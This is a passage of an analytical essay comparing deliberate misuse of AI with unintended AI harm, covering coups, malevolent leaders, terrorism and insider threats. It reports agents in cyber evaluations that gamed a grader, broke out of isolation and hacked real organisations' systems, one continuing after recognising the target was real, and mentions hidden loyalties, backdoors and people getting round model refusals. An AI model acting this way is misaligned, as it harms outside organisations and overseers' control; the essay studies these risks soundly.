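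Current training methods show the same tension on a smaller scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more valuable to everyone, including criminals, and training for harmlessness is supposed to make it refuse criminals' requests. A related method called constitutional AI replaces most of the human judgements with those of another model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the method's developers acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

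Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude only that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. How much they raise it depends on who the malicious person is. A model that follows a decent developer's rules will refuse a customer who asks for a weapon, so better alignment reduces that risk, but it offers no protection if the developer wants the weapon.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, even if no rogue system ever appears. He also argues that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A company would struggle to sell an agent that ignores its instructions, so research that makes agents reliable also gives companies more reason to build them.

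The table sets out what each side expects, depending on whether the holder can control the system and whether he means harm.

| | Benign holder | Malicious holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable system** | *Bengio and Amodei:* large benefits, provided that no malicious person gets access. *Yudkowsky and Soares:* a good outcome is possible, but nobody knows how to build such a superintelligence. | *Bengio and Amodei:* mass killing or a seizure of power, perhaps with a system well short of superintelligence. *Yudkowsky and Soares:* real harm from weaker systems, but no malicious person could control a superintelligence either. |
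| **Uncontrollable system** | *Bengio and Amodei:* a possible catastrophe, which better technical methods might prevent. *Yudkowsky and Soares:* if it is superintelligent, everyone dies. | *Bengio and Amodei:* a possible catastrophe, which the holder may cause on purpose by releasing the system. *Yudkowsky and Soares:* if it is superintelligent, everyone dies, exactly as with a benign holder. |

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone will have an obedient superintelligence, and less about what it could do. If developers learn to control very capable systems, the outcome will depend on who has them. As alignment looks more likely to succeed, malicious people therefore account for a larger share of the remaining danger, which explains Bengio's recent change of emphasis.

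### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. No malicious person was involved, and nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of them got stuck and searched outside services for solutions, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running a second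 OpenAI model copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then went back to trying to find the solution.

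Some agents gave up their own tasks and began collecting credentials, information and access for the group. This is a small example of the instrumental convergence thesis, which predicts that agents will gather resources useful for many purposes. There is no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

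OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents across six runs. In each, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It had also said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. Claude found real systems and attacked them as if they were part of the exercise.

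The most serious of the three incidents exposed credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to get further into a security company it had not set out to attack. In the third, Claude broke into a company's web application. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

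The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

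Under Google DeepMind's definitions, most of what Claude did was probably a mistake, because it had false information about its situation. Opus 4.7's decision to continue looks more like misalignment, because by then it had enough information to foresee the harm. That reading is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it saw no model "pursuing a goal of its own", since Opus 4.7 was still pursuing the goal it had been given, at the expense of a company outside the exercise. The OpenAI case is clearer, because OpenAI itself says that its models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

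Sceptics see both cases as badly run tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier warning signs. OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic largely agrees with the sceptics about its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

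The sceptics' reading fits Anthropic's case well, because Claude had received false information and used an open connection, but it fits OpenAI's less well. Better monitoring would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner, but poor monitoring doesn't explain why they attacked, and they had to defeat the controls that separated them from the internet. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Outside checks are limited so far. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

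These incidents are evidence that an AI system can do serious damage when nobody intends any. They also fit the order-of-arrival argument, because two of the leading developers had the problem with models that few others could have built. But the harm was far from catastrophic, and the agents were trying to get a test answer, not control over people. OpenAI also expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A malicious person could then ask one of those models to carry out such an attack.

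### Surveys that separate the two causes

Few surveys ask researchers to compare deliberate with unintended harm, and the ones that do so measure different things. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 11 per cent of AI researchers said malicious use worried them most, 10 per cent said misuse, and 3 per cent said out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. These figures suggest more concern about deliberate harm, but malicious use includes fraud and fake images, which are already common. Someone can worry most about fraud and still think that misalignment is the more likely cause of a catastrophe.

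*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked a more specialised group about priorities. Its respondents leaned slightly against devoting more resources to addressing the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, which the write-up calls surprising for that audience. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos to read before polling them. The result also doesn't show which danger respondents considered greater, since they may have thought that work on a large danger already had plenty of money.

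The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three scenarios involved AI systems with goals that people had not intended, one was a war made possible or worse by AI, and one was intentional misuse other than war. The median probabilities for the five scenarios were fairly similar, although respondents disagreed considerably.

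The scenarios received similar figures, but three involved unintended goals and only one involved misuse. Adding them together puts unintended goals well ahead of misuse, at perhaps three to one, or three to two if war counts as deliberate harm. This ratio is rough because medians don't add up neatly and because it depends partly on how the surveyors divided the possibilities. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the survey, says that people who find the whole subject foolish may not have replied to earlier surveys. The absence of the 60 researchers who did not answer this one could have skewed it in the same way. The answers also predate the agents that attacked Hugging Face by several years.

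## The case that governments, company leaders and insiders are the actors to fear

Limits on compute stop most people from training a dangerous AI system, but they don't stop the governments and companies that already own the chips. Reducing the number of capable actors makes the world much safer only if the remaining few are unlikely to do harm. Some researchers doubt that they are, and worry most about people who are already powerful, because an obedient AI system could help them take control of a country or the world.

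### States as weapon makers

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued that misuse is a radically different problem depending on who does it. He thinks that states, and armies in particular, probably build most of the worst biological weapons, whereas people who worry about AI and biological weapons usually imagine terrorists using a model that a developer has published.

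If he is right, some policies may need to be reversed. People who mainly fear terrorists will want developers to keep model weights secret. But a hostile state will have capable models whether or not anyone publishes them, and open models could help its potential victims defend themselves.

History gives Ngo some support. Fifteen countries are known to have developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The Soviet Union secretly continued its programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. However, this is better evidence that states can build such weapons than that they want to use them. Most of these governments never used the weapons in war. The main exception is Japan, which attacked Chinese cities with them in the 1930s and 1940s.

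States also have an advantage because a mass attack takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at any one of them fails altogether. Sandberg and Nelson modelled biological attacks this way in 2020 and concluded that powerful actors are currently the greater danger, even though weak ones are more numerous. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a lone attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each one while a government has an 80 per cent chance. The lone attacker's chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the government's is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Lone attackers would need about 33,000 attempts to match one attempt by a government.

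AI could narrow this gap. If it raised the loner's chance of success at each step to 30 per cent, about 135 attempts by loners would match one by the government. Sandberg and Nelson accept that their conclusion may change as technology makes the steps easier. The comparison also leaves out how likely each actor is to make an attempt, and a government may be far less likely to do so than a fanatic.

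### Leaders who want to do harm

Some leaders may be much more willing than others to harm people. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) define malevolence by four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving people for personal gain, with no concern for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

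These traits tend to occur together, and many people have them to a slight degree. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people who have at least some of them to an extreme degree, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

Althaus and Baumann give two reasons why Machiavellian and narcissistic people often reach power. Such people tend to be obsessed with power and fame, so they try harder to get them, and ruthlessness may help them succeed. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. The most dangerous are probably patient people who control their impulses and pretend to be selfless, rather than the impulsive, violent people whom psychologists study in prisons.

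A limit on compute gives no protection against these people. Under such a limit, anyone who wants to direct a frontier training run has to rise to the top of a government or a large company, and Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be unusually good at doing so.

Althaus and Baumann worry more about malevolent leaders than about people who want humanity to die out. One of them later explained in an online discussion that malevolent leaders are plausibly a much larger group. He wrote that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would not have wanted to destroy the world but did enormous harm.

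Advanced AI would give such a leader new ways to do harm. People with these traits take more risks, so a malevolent head of an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a misaligned system. They also make threats more readily, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate. In the worst case that Althaus and Baumann describe, a dictator uses an obedient AI to gain control of the world and other advanced technology to avoid death. The dictatorship might then never end, whereas past tyrannies often weakened when the tyrant died.

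Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the historical evidence for their argument is limited. Historians may notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good. Political instability and extremist ideology may also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann reply that some leaders of fairly autocratic states, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, adopted relatively beneficial policies. These examples make it plausible that a leader's character matters when little else restrains him, but there are too few of them to show how much.

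Later writers built on this work by rating actors on their aims, their willingness to act on them, and their resources. They rank aims by how directly each would lead to catastrophe, with wanting everyone dead at the top, wanting a world war next, and wanting to win elections at any cost further down. A doomsday cult therefore has the worst aims but few resources, while an ambitious head of government may have milder aims and an army. The writers add that resources can change faster than the other two factors, for instance when a billionaire funds a small extremist group.

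### Taking power without followers

Amodei treats the seizure of power as a separate danger from mass killing. In his January 2026 essay, he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of 50 million geniuses more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He asks whether terrorists could use some of them to kill more people, which he calls "misuse for destruction". He also asks whether a dictator or "rogue corporate actor" who controlled all of them could dominate the world, which he calls "misuse for seizing power".

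Amodei fears AI in the hands of autocrats mainly because today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. AI systems might have no such limits, he says in a passage the blogger Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools that worry Amodei most: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each citizen over years, and AI advisers on strategy.

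Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AXRP's interview with Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, begins with how people stage coups without AI (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). The leader of an ordinary coup needs soldiers to follow him, officials to keep the state running, and many others to stand aside, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. If AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, he would need far fewer people.

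Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Real coups can survive some refusals, and soldiers often wait to see what others do, so these figures exaggerate the difference. But a plot that needs fewer people is usually easier to keep secret and to carry out.

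The plotter also needs the AI systems to be loyal to him. A head of state might openly order that the army's systems obey him alone. A developer might instead train a system to seem neutral while it secretly serves him. A government that bought this system for its army or ministries would be installing one that serves the developer. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later systems it helps build. Alternatively, a few people inside a company or government might get sole use of a system far stronger than anyone else's.

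Hidden loyalties would be hard to find for the same reason as unintended goals. Ngo compares two problems that researchers usually treat separately: detecting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model and triggered by certain inputs, and detecting a misaligned model that behaves well until it detects a chance to pursue its own goals. In both cases, testers are looking for rare inputs that would make the model behave completely differently, so progress on one should help with the other.

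Ngo therefore proposes that researchers stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment and instead study "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge of such a group, and he thinks they usually wouldn't need to know. This seems right for much of the technical work, such as monitoring. It is less convincing for deterrence, because the threat of prison may stop a human plotter but probably wouldn't stop an AI system.

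Company leaders, like heads of state, could attempt such a seizure. Amodei wrote that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he found it "somewhat awkward" to say so. According to Axios, his reasons are that these companies control large data centres, train the frontier models, know best how to use them, and can influence many millions of users. They could, for instance, use their products to "brainwash" those users.

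Zvi reports that Amodei's list of actors puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, other autocracies third and AI companies fourth. Zvi calls the companies' low place "curious". Amodei has an obvious interest in this order, since he runs one of the companies and sells AI to the US military. But there is also a fair argument for it, because China's government already has an army and a surveillance state, and no AI company has either.

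### Insiders

An employee of an AI company can use its compute without paying for it. That employee may be a spy for a foreign state, or someone who joined in good faith and later became an extremist.

He does have to hide what he is doing, and his colleagues would probably notice a secret training run that took thousands of chips away from other work. Running a finished model for a harmful purpose, or changing its training slightly to give it a hidden loyalty, takes much less compute and would be easier to hide. OpenAI didn't act on early warnings before the Hugging Face attack, so a careful employee might also escape notice for some time.

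An employee might leak a model because he thinks his company has too much power. He would be mistaken rather than malicious, but the leak could still give malicious people access to the model.

The closest historical parallel is the anthrax letters sent to politicians and journalists in the United States in 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI found that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, had planned and carried out the attacks alone, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation into 2001 Anthrax Attacks* (2010). Ivins had studied anthrax for many years at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, which works on defences against biological weapons, so he already had access to a laboratory and anthrax.

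No court tested the case against Ivins. The Department of Justice says he was the only suspect when he died of an overdose in July 2008, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reports that he would probably have faced charges if he had lived. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The department replied in its *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* that the science had still given investigators a critical lead.

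If the FBI is right, Ivins is an exception to Amodei's suggestion that skilled biologists have too much to lose to attack anyone. The case also shows how hard it can be to identify an insider. Investigators didn't begin to concentrate on his laboratory until 2005, and the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on how they ruled out another scientist, Steven Hatfill.

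However, five deaths are far from a catastrophe, and such attacks have been extremely rare among the many thousands of scientists who work with dangerous organisms. Anthrax also hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the letters harmed only people exposed to them or to the spores that leaked from them. An insider who misused a powerful AI system might do harm that spread much further.

### Whether powerful people would do it

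Powerful people usually want to rule, which requires living subjects. This is a good reason to think a government or a company leader is less likely than a doomsday cult to try to kill everyone. But a permanent seizure of power is itself a catastrophe, and people who seek power can kill millions in the process, as Stalin and Mao did.

They can also start wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* calls war perhaps the most worrying form of misuse, because new technologies have often been destructive in war and some AI-enabled weapons look feasible soon. Many wars begin without a malevolent leader, so this danger doesn't depend on Althaus and Baumann's account of personality.

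Someone who wants to rule may also wrongly believe that his AI systems obey him. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had goals of their own, they could use the coup to take power instead of him. An attempted coup could therefore end in the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, even though the plotter wanted only to rule.

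Another objection is that powerful actors have a lot to lose, so others can deter them. A terrorist may be willing to die and hard to find, but a government is easy to locate and has cities and an economy to protect. Fear of retaliation is probably one reason no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and still punish them. Coups are hard to deter because foreign governments seldom go to war over one, and a successful plotter controls the courts that would have tried him. Deterrence between states could also fail if one of them gained a large lead in AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This comparison is a guess about future systems, and it ignores nuclear weapons, which might still let the weaker country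 deter the stronger one. Althaus and Baumann would add that malevolent leaders take extreme risks, so threats that restrain most leaders may not work on them.

The objection that institutions already limit powerful people is harder to answer. In many countries, courts, elections and a free press constrain governments. Companies answer to boards and regulators, and their employees can resign or talk to journalists. Althaus and Baumann themselves think that checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy are probably among the best defences against malevolent leaders, and that democracies plausibly choose better leaders.

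The main reply is that these institutions work only because people carry out orders and can refuse to. A court's rulings, for example, matter only if officials and soldiers obey them. Amodei argues that trained professionals are more likely than a drone army to object to an unlawful order. He also argues that democracy depends on the economy's need for ordinary people. Citizens who can strike or withhold taxes have some power over their rulers, and they would lose much of it if AI did most of the work.

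This reply concerns the future, since Amodei says a fully automated drone army sounds like science fiction today. For now, anyone planning a coup needs many people, and existing institutions give those people ways to resist. Amodei wants governments to introduce new safeguards in the meantime. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, that a legal panel or the judiciary be able to switch the weapons off, and that governments ban their domestic use. He also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do, because he thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

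However, these limits would reduce the power of the people who would have to adopt them. A well-meaning government might accept them because it fears what its successors could do, but a malevolent one would have strong reasons to refuse, or to accept them in public and give its systems a hidden loyalty.

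## Who has wanted mass destruction, and how far they have got

Very few groups have set out to destroy humanity or civilisation, and none has come close. This record is better evidence about malicious actors than a guess such as Bostrom's one person in a million. But it is hard to interpret, because the absence of catastrophes could mean that hardly anyone wants one or that many people do but lack the means.

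In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) complained that researchers had written a great deal about dangerous technologies and hardly anything about who would use them. Torres compares two imaginary worlds. The first is populated by pacifists, nearly all of whom have access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. The second is populated by psychopaths, and has only one such weapon, which a quarter of them can use. The psychopaths make the second world seem more dangerous, even though it has fewer kinds of weapon and fewer people can use them.

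### The types of people who might want it

Someone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to accept his own death and want everyone else to die too. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) uses this test to rule out most of the actors people worry about. Al-Qaeda and North Korea want to change the world or rule part of it, so they need it to survive. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he expects to outlive him. However, someone who brings about the collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny may hope to live through it.

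Torres lists five types of agent that might still cause a catastrophe on purpose. One is a superintelligent machine, which belongs mostly to the dispute about AI with unintended goals. The other four are rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who want destruction for personal reasons.

Torres thinks that idiosyncratic actors are probably the most numerous. Examples include the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who lost a planning dispute with his town. In 2004 Heemeyer spent two hours knocking down the town's buildings with an armoured bulldozer, then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres can only guess how such people would have used weapons they never had, but believes that the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed a button that killed everyone, and asks what someone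 like Heemeyer would do if his grudge was against civilisation.

Some ecoterrorists think humanity must disappear so that other species can live. Others, such as Ted Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, want to end industrial civilisation and let people survive without it. Torres acknowledges that the great majority of environmental movements have been peaceful. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to die out by having no more children, rejects violence and coercion.

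Torres worries more about religious terrorists, especially those who believe they are fighting in the last battle of history. Such people needn't care about offending supporters or what happens to the world afterwards. But Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in California in 1997 attacked nobody, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected its own followers to survive the war it hoped to start.

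Torres also considers people who would cause a catastrophe by accident. If 500 people each had access to a doomsday button, and each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance of disaster within a decade would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Limiting access therefore has some value even if almost nobody wants to do harm.

### Why groups are rarer than individuals

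In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) agree with Bostrom that among eight billion people at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they think one person would find it very hard to do so much harm, and that a group usually needs members who all want the same thing. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and excitement. The researchers doubt that any of these would persuade someone to help end the world. They think a group trying to do so would therefore need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for everyone's death.

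Kallenborn and Ackerman consider three ideologies to be the most plausible motives for mass destruction. The first is cathartic utopianism, which holds that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Many people with such beliefs only wait for God or fate to act, but Kallenborn and Ackerman are concerned about those who think they must do it themselves. The second is extreme environmentalism. The third, strong negative utilitarianism, holds that the overriding moral aim is to reduce suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to favour a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end all suffering by killing everyone painlessly.

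Kallenborn and Ackerman had seen no violent group that explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Since then, one man has acted on a related belief. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who thought it wrong to bring people into existence without their consent, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. His case fits Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument fairly well, since he had an extreme aim and very little ability to achieve it.

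AI could make the small number of world-ending ideologies less reassuring. If one person could use AI systems to do the work of a research team, he would no longer have to find companions who shared his wish for mass destruction or persuade anybody else of his reasons. Davidson and his co-authors fear the same change in coups, where AI systems might replace soldiers who could refuse an order.

### Three routes to the end of the world

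Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse. They could attack humanity directly or trick states into doing so, for instance by starting a nuclear war. They could act as an "existential spoiler" by sabotaging a defence against some other danger, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Or they could cause systemic harm, in which an attack with a smaller aim leaves the world less able to deal with larger dangers. For example, a government might respond to a terrorist attack by removing the safeguards from a superintelligent AI and sending it to hunt the attackers.

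A direct attack requires scientific skill and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, even one with state support. Sabotaging a defence may require only guns or explosives, but it would matter only in the rare case that the defence was essential at that moment and nobody could repair it in time. Systemic harm also depends on a long series of decisions by other people. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore rate the chance that terrorists will destroy humanity or civilisation in the near and medium future as "extremely low".

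Kallenborn and Ackerman briefly discuss how the computing power needed for a superintelligence would affect terrorists' chances of getting one. Terrorists would find it hard if building one takes a massive data centre, advanced supercomputers or extraordinary programming skill, but might find it much easier if a laptop and a connection to the cloud are enough. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that even the need for a data centre might not keep terrorists out, because a radicalised computer scientist could already work in one. In a shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, they suggest that terrorists might benefit once other people have made the necessary breakthroughs for peaceful purposes. A superintelligence might therefore be out of terrorists' reach when somebody first builds it but within their reach later.

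Kallenborn and Ackerman's conclusion covers only extinction, global collapse or something very close to either. They say that a nuclear bomb in New York would be catastrophic but not existential. Their "extremely low" therefore doesn't apply to an attack that killed five million people, which most definitions would count as a catastrophe. They also leave out governments, and treat permanent tyranny separately because scholars disagree about whether it is an existential risk. They accept that including it would add many possible perpetrators, since far more people want to rule the world than to wipe out humanity. Their ratings of each route are preliminary judgements, with no numerical probabilities.

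### What Aum Shinrikyo got for its money

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a rich group with apocalyptic aims can do. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the cult turned to violence after failing to win seats in Japan's parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes.

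Few terrorist groups have had as much money as Aum Shinrikyo. Investigators for the US Senate reported in 1995 that it had tens of thousands of followers, most of them in Russia, and about a billion dollars in assets. It recruited scientists and bought a sheep station in Australia, where it looked for uranium. Most estimates put its spending on chemical weapons at around $30 million.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed senior members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, and judged its biological programme a failure. Aum tried several times between 1990 and 1993 to spread disease or toxins, but as far as anyone knows these attempts killed nobody. It had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, though its large sarin factory never worked as planned. Its sarin attack on the city of Matsumoto in 1994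 killed eight people. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured thousands, by Kallenborn and Ackerman's count. Torres gives 12 deaths, as early reports did.

Aum's sarin killed 21 people at a cost of $30 million, or about $1.4 million per death. The September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry. They killed nearly 3,000 people, at less than $200 per death. Someone who only wanted to kill as many people as possible would have done far better to copy al-Qaeda than Aum.

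Danzig and his colleagues were not reassured by Aum's failures. They thought its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, and that Aum had rushed the attack because it expected a police raid. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

Aum's history also gives some support to Amodei's fear of a model that can guide an amateur through months of technical work. The cult had money, premises, time and the wish to kill, but it mostly lacked the practical knowledge to make its projects work. An AI system might supply some of that knowledge. However, Aum also had organisational problems: it chose scientists from among its own believers, kept them working in secret and made them serve a leader who expected miracles. Better advice would not have solved all of these problems, and the cult might have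 ignored it.

RISE, a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, had the more extreme aim of killing off humanity and then repopulating the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. It had almost no means of doing this, and the police arrested its two teenage leaders in 1972, before they had hurt anyone. Aum and RISE both expected some people to survive, so neither was willing to use a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

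### How much money each kind of actor has

Official figures give a rough idea of the resources other malicious actors might have. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys household wealth. The 9/11 Commission reported the CIA's estimate of al-Qaeda's annual spending. The Department of Justice has estimated how much LockBit, a criminal group that locked its victims' computers, collected in ransoms. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the US Department of Defense publishes its budget requests.

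| Actor | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $192,900 | Wealth of the median US household in 2022 (Federal Reserve) |
| Terrorist group | About $30 million | Al-Qaeda's spending per year before September 2001 (9/11 Commission) |
| Criminal group | At least $500 million | LockBit's ransom income, 2019 to 2024 (Department of Justice) |
| Sanctioned state | About $1.5 billion | One North Korean theft, February 2025 (FBI) |
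| Major state | About $850 billion | US defence budget request for 2025 (Department of Defense) |

The table mixes wealth, income, thefts and budgets, so only large differences between its rows are meaningful. Some actors are also far richer than is typical for their row. Aum's billion dollars was more than 30 times al-Qaeda's annual spending, and some individuals are billionaires. But in general, the number of possible actors falls steeply as their resources rise, from billions of individuals to a handful of major states. If a dangerous system costs as much to build as the frontier models in the next section, only the actors in the bottom rows of the table can pay for it.

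The actors in the middle rows may also be less willing to cause mass destruction than a doomsday cult. LockBit's members wanted to get rich, which requires living victims who can pay, and North Korea's government wants to survive. Either might still sell a dangerous system to someone else or use one recklessly.

### How malicious groups use AI now

The best evidence about terrorists' use of AI comes from former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed them in summer 2025 and early 2026. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), they describe using AI for several years. Her report draws on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

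Earlier research had found that terrorists used AI mainly for propaganda. Juelich's interviewees said both of Boko Haram's factions also used it to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives, and plan and review attacks. One said his group had once sent 200 fighters on a raid and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough.

The factions organised their use of AI carefully. Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, brought laptops to the camps and trained selected commanders. One session was for 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up special units to manage paid accounts on several AI services, and ordinary fighters had to send their questions through their commanders. When a model refused to answer, trained users could often get round the refusal or switch accounts.

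These accounts are the interviewees' memories of their own side, and Juelich doesn't claim to have measured how much AI improved Boko Haram's attacks or to have found any that would have been impossible without it. Some interviewees may also have overrated AI. One told her that "we believe it knows everything", according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so most of their experience was with models far weaker than today's.

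In a more direct test in spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the systems for help with a bombing that would kill many people and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. All four systems refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. But the investigators got usable information from each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

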